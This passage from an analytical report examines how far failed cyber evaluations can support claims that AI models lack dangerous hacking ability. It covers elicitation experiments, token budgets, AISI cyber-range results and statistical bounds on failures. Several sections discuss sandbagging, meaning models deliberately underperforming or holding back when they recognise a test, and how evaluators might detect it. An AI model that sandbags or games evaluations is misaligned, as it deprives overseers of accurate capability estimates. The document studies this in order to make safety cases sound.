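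The panel's figure for scheming could be included in the miss rate. In the earlier example, a miss rate of 0.05 raised belief in inability from 0.70 to 0.98. Suppose there is also a 19% chance that a capable model would hold back without being caught. The miss rate becomes 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.05, or about 0.23, and belief rises only to 0.91. If the chance of holding back is 50%, belief rises to 0.82. How strongly every failed test supports inability therefore depends on a number whose only source so far is GPT-4o-mini.

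When parts of an argument affect one another, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each part depends on the others. In their example from ordinary software testing, which uses invented numbers, a faulty program at first passes its tests 33% of the time, largely because the method of judging its output is poor. Requiring a specification that is easy to test against lowers this to 13%. Evaluators could build a similar network for a hacking test to see whether weak tools, poor prompts or sandbagging contributes most to the miss rate.

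### Objections to quantified confidence

One of the implausible results that Graydon and Holloway found is especially relevant to inability. They took an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every listed hazard, and lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%. The confidence in safety calculated by the technique fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. An inability case depends on a complete list of routes to harm, so a technique with this fault would hide the case's most serious doubt.

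Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so the same change reduces confidence in safety from 76.5% to 0.009%. They also calculate probabilities only for arguments that have already passed the logical checks of Assurance 2.0. One very doubtful sub-claim in twenty may barely lower an average, but an assessor should already have rejected the argument.

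This answers the counterexamples, but it also means that the template can't be given a figure as it stands, because several of its defeaters are unresolved. Barrett and colleagues themselves write that probabilities above an unresolved defeater are meaningless, and their fragment has two such defeaters. Graydon and Holloway also made the broader complaint that nobody had shown, by experiment or historical study, that safety practitioners could get trustworthy results from these techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby's derivations and worked examples do not provide that evidence.

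Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantitative methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in assurance cases. Thirteen viewed these methods negatively, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. At most two mentioned Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence, so the interviews are poor evidence about that method.

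A number also doesn't show how much the person who chose it knew. A 19% chance of scheming looks the same whether it comes from a simulated panel or from years of controlled trials. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) therefore propose calling a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and uncertain otherwise. For knowledge to count as strong, the evidence must, among other things, point consistently in one direction, and assessors must have looked for evidence against the claim. As in Assurance 2.0, doubt about a side-claim passes to the claim above it. The method avoids false precision, but most inability cases would come out as uncertain, which does not help a developer decide what to work on. Hafver and colleagues had not yet tried it on a real case.

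Longer arguments also tend to score lower, as Bloomfield and Rushby show with a calculation. If each claim depends on four parts and every part at the bottom has a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.96 after one level and below 0.1 after four levels, when there are 256 parts. A developer could therefore improve the score by deleting an awkward side-claim, such as the template's assumption that nothing else hid the model's ability.

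They reply that a longer argument may consist of smaller steps that are easier to justify. For example, two small steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.90, which is better than one large step at 0.8. They also let assessors adjust the results by hand to reflect strong justifications, although Barrett and colleagues object that this is subjective and makes results harder to reproduce. The logical check should catch a deleted side-claim, but only if the assessor notices that it is missing.

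All of these researchers distrust the final figure to some degree. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers mainly to compare arguments and find their weak points, and Barrett and colleagues agree after trying the method. They also suggest rewriting the top claim to include a probability, for instance that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a stated loss is below a stated percentage. A developer could argue for this with more confidence than for a claim of no unacceptable risk, but would need evidence about how often attacks happen and what they cost, as well as test scores.

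### Which doubt to investigate first

The order in which a developer investigates defeaters affects how much work is wasted. Barrett and colleagues would begin with defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system, since such changes may make other investigations irrelevant. They rank the rest with a score:

```
score  =  (probability + impact) / effort
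```

Probability is the chance that the defeater is true, and impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the defeater turned out to be false. Effort is a judgement between 0 and 1. Each of the three also has a weight, which Barrett and colleagues set to 1 in their example.

The comparison covers two defeaters from the seven-day fragment. D1 is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, which casts doubt on the evidence for monitoring. D2 is that decision-makers under pressure have ignored shutdown procedures, which casts doubt on whether a successful drill represents real conditions. Refuting D1 would raise the first 0.6 in the fragment to 0.85, and refuting D2 would raise the 0.8 for withdrawal to 0.9. By the product method, refuting D1 would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting D2 would raise it to 0.20.

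| | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| D2 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developer should therefore investigate D1 first. The confidence arithmetic barely affects this result, because without impact the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impacts are about a tenth the size of the probabilities and recommend testing different weights. But changing the weight on effort would never change the order, since it divides every score by the same number. A team short of staff therefore could not use it to favour investigations that take little effort, as Barrett and colleagues intend.

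Because the formula adds probability to impact, a defeater with no impact can still rank high. If it is 90% likely to be true and needs an effort of 0.5, it scores 1.8, ahead of D1. The formula also treats defeaters as unrelated, although Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that one investigation may help to settle several of them.

If all the defeaters on the capability branch had equal impact and effort, the formula would rank D8.3 last, because the panel gave scheming only 19%. But if D8.3 is true, the evaluators can't rely on any of the model's low scores, and the developer may have to replace the whole inability argument. D8.3 is therefore among the defeaters that force the widest changes, so a developer who follows the steps in order would investigate it before calculating any scores with the formula.

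## Experiments in which better elicitation turned failure into success

The template's side-claim C7.x, that the evaluators drew out the model's ability, is easier to test than most claims in an inability case. A team can take a model that did badly on a set of hacking exercises, improve the set-up, and run the same model on the same exercises again. If the score jumps, the poor set-up was an undercutting defeater. The table lists four such results, newest first. The last column gives a claim a developer could have made from the first score alone.

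| Model and tasks | What changed | First score | Later score | Claim the first score suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model, narrow cyber tasks (2026) | 20 times as many tokens per attempt | tasks of about 40 minutes | tasks of about 4 hours | It cannot reliably do two hours of expert work |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, 36 high-school exercises (2025) | under $36 of extra computing | 58% | over 81% | It fails two school exercises in five |
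| GPT-4o, 85 high-school exercises (2024) | tools, planning, more steps, five attempts | 26 solved | 79 solved | It cannot do most school exercises |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow tests (2024) | room to reason, tools, ten attempts | 5% | 100% | It can hardly exploit a simple flaw |

### Larger budgets for each attempt

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and evaluators usually limit how many an agent may use on one attempt. An agent that reaches the limit fails the exercise, even if it was close to finishing. In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how this limit affects the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. The first row of the table shows one model's horizon at 2.5 million and at 50 million tokens. For the most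 capable models, AISI's fitted trend shows a rise from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. These tend to be the tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, so a low limit produces failures where reliable results matter most to an inability case.

AISI had described the problem in March 2026, after it and the security company Irregular reran parts of their private test suites with much higher token limits. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The limits had mattered less for older models, which lost track of long tasks and recovered badly from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more money. Recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. A developer who justified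 a limit in 2024 by showing that extra tokens made little difference might well have been right, but that justification would fail for a newer model on the same exercises.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag exercises in which the agents had a larger budget and some simple extra help. Software summarised their earlier work when the record grew too long, and they were told whether they had solved the exercise. The researchers did not tailor the agents to particular exercises, and they regard the scores as a lower bound on what elicitation could achieve.

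An amateur could do the same. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated networks by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost around $10 and its most expensive run less than $60. The data analyst in the template has up to $1,000, enough for about a hundred average runs. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, a single AISI test at 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper attempt may be less likely to succeed.

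The token limit also distorts forecasts. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months in low-budget tests, they would double about every three months in high-budget tests. A developer who relied on the low-budget trend would then schedule its next tests too late.

### What an attacker can buy for $36

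An attacker can also spend computing power on improving the agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent could be improved in eight hours of computing on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, without outside help or a stronger model. They mainly used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download and modify. The exercises in the table came from InterCode-CTF, a benchmark based on a competition for high-school students.

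Wei and colleagues compared five methods: giving the agent more attempts, allowing more steps in each attempt, having the model revise its instructions after a failure, training it on its own successes, and having it redesign its agent software. Revising the instructions worked best, and the gain over the baseline could exceed 40%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 58% baseline is the average for a single attempt, whereas the higher figure counts an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Counting any success is fair for an attacker who has a copy of the target and can start again after each failure, since it is usually obvious when an attack has worked. But many real systems lock accounts or alert defenders after failed attempts, so the attacker may get only one chance, and the gains in that setting were smaller. How much this defeater matters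 therefore depends on the wording of the claim. It threatens "M cannot find flaws in a program that the attacker has downloaded" far more than "M cannot break into a monitored network at the first attempt".

### Two results from 2024

The 2024 experiments tested models that are long out of date, so their scores don't show what current models can do. They are still useful because they separate the causes of a low score more clearly than the newer work does.

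In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) introduced the Meta benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first scored 5%. They concluded that language models in their present state "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense." Their test gave the model a program's source code and required an answer with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's team that searches for software flaws, designed Naptime to let the model reason at length, run programs and check its answers.

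Glazunov and Brand also repeated the original test, which separates the effect of extra attempts from that of the better set-up. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo with the original prompt scored 2% on one attempt and 20% with twenty attempts. With Naptime, it scored 71% on a single attempt. All the successes in the repeated test were partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 50% however many attempts they allowed.

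On a second group of tests, with more complicated memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16% to 76%, but not all of the gain came from better elicitation. A tool that made crashes easier to detect was enough to raise the single-attempt score to 32%, so some of the original failures were probably due to the scoring, which is an undermining defeater. Many of the tests also had an easy, unintended solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score was 55%.

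Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% on the buffer overflow tests with Naptime and twenty attempts, and up to 72% after Glazunov and Brand added a single sentence saying what the exercise required. Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 21% in twenty attempts with it and 19% without it. This suggests a real lack of ability but doesn't establish it, because Glazunov and Brand expected the extra sentence to help this model too and gave no score for it.

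Glazunov and Brand thought language models still needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work, and they did not argue that the models were already dangerous. Bhatt and colleagues may therefore have been right about attacks in 2024, even though their scores were poor evidence for their conclusion.

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported a score of 95% on InterCode-CTF, where researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier published 29%. Better elicitation can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0, while Turtayev and colleagues, at Palisade Research, combined GPT-4o with o1-preview, a stronger model that wrote the plans. The table gives their results for GPT-4o alone. Allowing ten attempts in the original set-up raised its score from 26 exercises to 43, and the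 improved agent solved 79 with five attempts.

No single change explains the rise. Starting from their best agent, which solved 81 exercises, Turtayev and colleagues undid one improvement at a time. Going back from 30 steps to 10 lost four exercises, removing the extra software lost three, and dropping the planning stage lost three. Restoring the original way of reading the model's commands lost eight, the most from any change to the set-up. If one improvement can partly make up for the lack of another, the losses from undoing them one at a time will add up to less than their combined effect.

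The final score may be somewhat too high. The agent occasionally submitted the flag of a different exercise, which suggests that some solutions were in its training data. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving the exercises, it got nine right, although seven seemed straightforward. Memorised answers probably don't explain most of the rise from 26 to 79, because GPT-4o had the same training both times, but extra attempts give a model more chances to guess.

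Evaluators can also inflate a score by tuning the set-up to the test exercises. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns against both this overfitting and underestimating a model. It asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect. In an inability case, overfitting is a cautious error because it makes the model look more capable. The record is still useful, because without it a developer might blame overfitting for any score too high to support the case.

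### When to stop trying

For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues' rule is to stop improving elicitation when further effort brings diminishing returns on a separate set of practice exercises. Ideally, evaluators should also know of no method that would predictably bring a large improvement.

"Diminishing returns" is ambiguous when applied to a token budget, because returns can be measured per token or per doubling. AISI found that success rates rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. If that amount is five percentage points, and going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds the first five, then adding the next five takes another 20 million tokens. The return per token halves with every doubling, so an evaluator could always say that returns are diminishing, even though the return per doubling stays about the same.

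McFadyen and colleagues use a more exact measure, the rate of improvement at the limit:

```
g  =  (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)
```

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth below 1 weak. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models they tested had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, so by this measure evaluators could have stopped there. On the 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still above the cut-off at 50 million tokens, so evaluators would have needed to continue.

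The cut-off is very strict for a suite of this size. Five runs on each of 71 exercises make 355 runs. If one of them succeeds in the second half of its budget, the score rises by 0.28 points and *g* is 0.94. If two do, *g* is 1.87 and the model counts as still improving. Luck could therefore decide the outcome, and McFadyen and colleagues offer the cut-off only as a descriptive convention. But a strict rule makes sense for an inability case, because even one late success on a hard exercise proves that the model can solve it.

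Even a flat curve shows only that more of the same would not help. In the Princeton experiment, allowing more than 40 steps per attempt brought no further gain, but other methods still did, so anyone who increased only the number of steps would have stopped too early. Repeated attempts with Meta's original prompt were also approaching a limit set by that prompt. McFadyen and colleagues add that time and step limits can produce a false plateau. Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to show that extra attempts and steps have stopped helping, but an inability case needs the same evidence for prompts, tools and training.

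Statistical software can answer the narrower question of when to stop repeating runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a program that ends repeated runs once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when the success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for. But optstop estimates how a model performs in a given set-up and does not test whether the set-up is good. If an agent lacks a tool it needs, the program will eventually produce a precise score near zero.

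AISI also suggests finding the budget that minimizes the cost per success. This cost falls at first as more attempts succeed, then rises as the extra budget goes to attempts that will fail anyway. The method doesn't work if the model never succeeds, because there is then no cost per success to calculate. A wealthy attacker may also be willing to pay well above the minimum.

Evaluators could more defensibly stop once they have spent the budget of the attacker named in the claim. Five runs on each of the 71 exercises, at $10 a run, would cost about $3,550. Spending the data analyst's full $1,000 on every exercise would total $71,000, which a company that trains frontier models can afford. Evaluators would still have to divide the money among different methods, because spending it all on repeated attempts with one prompt would repeat the mistake in the 2024 tests. The developer also needs a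 safety margin to cover states, which have no comparable limit, and the possibility that tokens become cheaper after release.

### A worked safety margin

Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds to address hidden improvements and private training data (D8.1 and D8.2), but they don't say how conservative the thresholds should be. AISI's results make it possible to estimate this for one source of improvement, a larger token budget.

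Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can complete, with an 80% chance of success, tasks that take an expert eight hours. The evaluators allow 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and attackers might use 50 million. For frontier models, that difference raised the time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, a factor of 7. The threshold in the test should therefore be

```
8 hours / 7  =  about 1.1 hours
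```

AISI puts the frontier at a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens. A model at that level would fail this test, even though its measured horizon is only a quarter of the dangerous level.

If tokens then became ten times cheaper, the same attackers could use 500 million. A sevenfold gain from a twentyfold budget means the horizon grows roughly as the budget raised to the power 0.65. A further tenfold increase in budget would multiply the horizon by about 4.5 (10^0.65), and the threshold would fall to about 15 minutes. This assumes the pattern continues at ten times the largest budget in AISI's estimate, which it may not. But a developer who wants a smaller margin would have to give a reason to expect the gains to stop.

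The margin covers only the gain from a larger token budget. Better agent software might add a further gain, but the two may overlap, so multiplying them could make the margin too large. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a margin measured on last year's model is likely to be too small for this year's.

Margins work less well for the percentage of exercises solved. GPT-4 Turbo gained 95 points on the buffer overflow tests. If the dangerous level had been 50%, subtracting that gain would have put the threshold at minus 45%, and no model can score below zero. Dividing by the twentyfold improvement gives a threshold of 2.5%, but scores near zero are too unstable to support a ratio. The model scored only 2% when Glazunov and Brand repeated the original test, so it would have passed, even though it solved every test with better elicitation.

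AISI has also described the gains from elicitation as comparable to using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. A model trained with a twentieth of the computing power of a dangerous one might therefore match it after good elicitation. If the safety margin has to be this large, developers can use the inability argument only for models well behind the frontier. For a stronger model, the developer would do better to test at the attacker's budget and keep the margin for improvements that nobody can test yet.

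### Sandbagging and signs of test awareness

More tokens and better tools may not help if a model is deliberately underperforming. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this, and that it mattered less in a case concerned only with misuse. A developer would need new evidence to make the first judgement about a 2026 model.

Their main safeguard is fine-tuning on worked solutions. In the Princeton experiment, training on just 33 successful runs improved Qwen's results on new exercises. However, those runs came from the model itself. A model that deliberately failed every exercise would supply none, so the evaluators would need solutions from people or another model. Training can also hide ability. When Wei and colleagues doubled the number of passes through the data from five to ten, the model's attempts became more alike, which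 reduced the chance that at least one of many would succeed. Evaluators should therefore test the original model as well as the fine-tuned one.

None of this shows whether fine-tuning recovers an ability a model is hiding. Evaluators could test that by training a copy of a model to fail unless the prompt contains a password, then asking a second team to restore its performance by fine-tuning, without the password. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because concealment trained into a model on purpose may be easier to undo than concealment that arose another way.

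If a model shows signs of recognising a test, such as a remark in its written reasoning, evaluators can no longer rule out that it held back by arguing that it couldn't tell a test from real use. The signs don't prove that it did hold back. Suppose a capable model would recognise the test in 40% of runs and hold back each time. The miss rate in the earlier example would then rise from 0.05 to 0.43, and a failed test would justify a confidence of only 0.84, instead of 0.98, that the model lacks the capability. Without evidence about what the model does after recognising a test, evaluators can justify only the lower figure, and even that may be too high if the model sometimes recognises a test without leaving a sign.

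The template's other check is whether ability grows smoothly from one model to the next. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A drop on a few tasks is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, and a model that held back on only those tasks would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. Sandbagging could also defeat the stopping rule, because a model that withholds an ability at every budget produces the same flat curve as a model that lacks it.

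## The UK's test networks: from repeated failure to success in every completed run

The elicitation experiments kept the model fixed and improved the set-up. In its cyber ranges, the AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tests one model after another on the same simulated network. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished AISI's simulation of a small company network. By December, two models had broken into a much harder network in every run they completed.

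### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI calls the small company network The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI counts the steps an agent completes, so it can measure progress even in a failed run. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. AISI built these earlier ranges with a weak route for the models to find.

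AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI allowed it 100 million tokens per run. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that in May AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model, which also finished Cooling Tower. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from monkfrom.earth and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

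| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was smaller than three successes against none suggests. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Since three of the ten Mythos runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, hardly more than Opus 4.6. The completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos is more capable. If both models were equally able and three of their twenty runs succeeded by luck, all three would be Mythos runs about one time in ten. A developer who cited Opus 4.6's ten failures as evidence of inability would have left out that it completed half the steps on average.

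Some of the older models had far less opportunity to succeed. AISI gave four of them only five runs each at the full budget, and it never ran GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7 beyond 10 million tokens.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary IT. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. That is an undercutting defeater, and here the evaluators published it with the result. The newer checkpoint finished the range a month later.

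Some press coverage overstated AISI's finding. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI had found the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks." AISI had written that it could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, because its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Nobody had tested the model on a hardened network, so there was not even a null result to support the article's claim.

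### Zero Energy

AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, so it built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, a simulation of the IT systems at an invented company whose research is commercially sensitive. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately build in a way to break in.

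The agents started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research. AISI told them only this goal, and nobody helped them during the runs. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
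| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives these run counts for the two Astra models, but reports only that Sol failed every attempt.

Tighter limits would have turned many of the successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra's eleven solutions took a median of 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have stopped at least six of them. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of its runs would have failed under the 50-million-token limit that AISI used for expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. A reader who saw only the scores from tests with these limits could have concluded that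 both models were unreliable at this kind of attack.

AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network.

Sol probably had the same advantage. If it did not, part of the difference between Sol and the Astra models would come from the range. Zorz places the error in the range's own router, so it would have affected any model that AISI ran on that version of the network. Thesis9 also describes the error as affecting the models in general and makes no exception for Sol. If AISI used the same version throughout, Sol failed despite the extra access and the comparison is fair.

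A comparison with The Last Ones is much looser. Models in that range also began with network access, but the two networks differ in size, defences and whether a route was planted. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but cannot say by how much.

### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of solving a range on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

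```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05
p  =  1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

At any higher success rate, a run of *n* failures would be rarer than one in twenty.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Opus 4.6's ten failures on The Last Ones are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. For a model with only five runs at the full budget, five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. If Sol had twelve attempts at Zero Energy, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the upper bound on its success rate is 22%.

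Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. At 3% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 23 attempts and 95% after 100. A developer who reports a hundred failures therefore cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that the model would probably succeed at least once in the next hundred attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, those attempts would total $16,800. They need not all target the same company, since a criminal gang may be content with any victim.

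Evaluators can lower the bound by paying for more runs. A bound of 1% needs 299 runs, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, though failures may cost more than successes because a failing agent tends to use its whole budget. A large developer could afford this, but the bound would still cover only one model in one set-up. If AISI stopped Sol too early or gave it an unsuitable prompt, all 299 runs would share the flaw. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

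The Astra results address one of these doubts by proving that the range is solvable, so Sol did not fail because the task was impossible. In Kaur's terms, the Astra models are a positive control with no misses in 23 completed runs, and the same formula gives an upper bound of about 12% on their pooled miss rate. But the Astra models are much stronger than Sol on this range. A model barely able to break into the network might need 100 hours or a hint, and 23 easy successes by stronger models do not show how often the test would miss such a model.

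Other evidence contradicts the idea that Sol lacks offensive skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol scored 94% on the network attack exercises and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Those exercises were too easy to separate the models, so on their own they would make the two look nearly equal. Zero Energy was hard enough that Sol scored zero, as a much weaker model would, and that result alone would suggest that only GPT-6 Astra could hack.

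A score of zero on a very hard test is therefore poor support for an inability claim. Goemans and colleagues reason from failure in the easiest scenario to failure in harder ones, but failure in a hard scenario does not imply failure in easier ones. The attacks now happening in Britain are much simpler than the one on Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. Attackers gained speed, scale and persistence from cheap models and existing tools. A model could help with such attacks without ever solving Zero Energy.

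### How long an inability claim lasts

The claim that Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower would have lasted about a month. The April result still held for the checkpoint AISI tested then, because the May test used a different one. Results from another version of the system are an undermining defeater, and a developer could easily have faced one here because both checkpoints had the same public name. A safety case that said only "Mythos Preview" would have appeared to cover the newer checkpoint, although its evidence came from the older one.

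The interval between OpenAI's models was longer, at about four months. Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, came out in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved it in every completed run, from 10 to 13 November. The real interval is shorter than four months, because GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also solved it in every completed run. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

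A developer could still claim that Sol fails on Zero Energy, since a newer model's success does not refute a claim about an older one. But a stronger model can indirectly make that claim outdated sooner. AISI found that the Astra models carried out original research and built or repaired their own tools during the attack, which it had never seen in its ranges. If someone published such a tool, a weaker model would only have to use it. Evaluators could check for this by giving Sol the Astra models' tools, or by fine-tuning it on their successful runs, and then testing it on a different network so that it could not repeat a solution.

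For claims about what the best available models cannot do, a rough estimate is possible if ability grows at a steady rate:

```
lifetime  =  doubling time × log2(dangerous level / measured level)
```

In the earlier example, the dangerous level is a time horizon of eight hours and the measured one is two, so ability has to double twice before the claim fails. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber ability doubled every eight months, which would take 16 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which reduces the total to about nine. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A developer who had used the November estimate to schedule the next review would have held it months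 too late.

The formula also assumes that the evaluators measured the model's full ability. If better elicitation would double the measured level, one of the two doublings has already happened, so the lifetime is half as long.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that AISI's work suggests freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects open models comparable in ability to the Astra models during 2027. The NCSC also considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Inability cases go out of date for the same reason, and the developer of an open model cannot respond by withdrawing it. If a developer and its reviewers take three months to prepare a case, a claim that stays valid for four months has only one month left at publication.

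### Doubts about the successes

Drawing conclusions about real attacks from a successful test also requires an argument. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched the network or responded to intrusions. The Astra models therefore didn't need to hide their activity from a security team. The absence of defenders is an undercutting defeater for the claim that the models can break into a company without being noticed by an alert security team.

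The likelihood ratio works here as it did for failures, except that the important figure is now the false-alarm rate, the chance that a model without the claimed ability would pass the test anyway. Suppose an assessor gives a 30% chance that a model can defeat an active security team. A model with this ability would certainly solve the range. Of the models that can beat only unwatched networks, perhaps 80% would also solve it every time and the other 20% never would. After one success, the assessor's belief rises only to

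```
0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8)  =  about 0.35
```

On these assumptions, any model that solves the range once will solve it every time, so eleven more successes on it would add nothing. The figures are invented, but they show why twelve successes in twelve runs can be overwhelming evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

Zorz and Thesis9 list other conditions that AISI reported. Some made the attack easier, and others may have made it harder:

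| Condition | Probable effect on the models |
|---|---|
| Nobody monitored the network | easier |
| The set-up error gave extra internal access | easier |
| AISI had turned off some built-in Windows protections for technical reasons | easier |
| The computers lacked the latest security updates | easier |
| The models had no internet access | harder |
| No human steered the agent | harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | unclear |

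A small, tidy network offers an attacker fewer ways in than a larger company's network, which has more old and forgotten systems and real users who can make mistakes. But it also gives the attacker less to search. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. That floor applies to attacks on a network like this one, and the models might do worse against a company with defenders.

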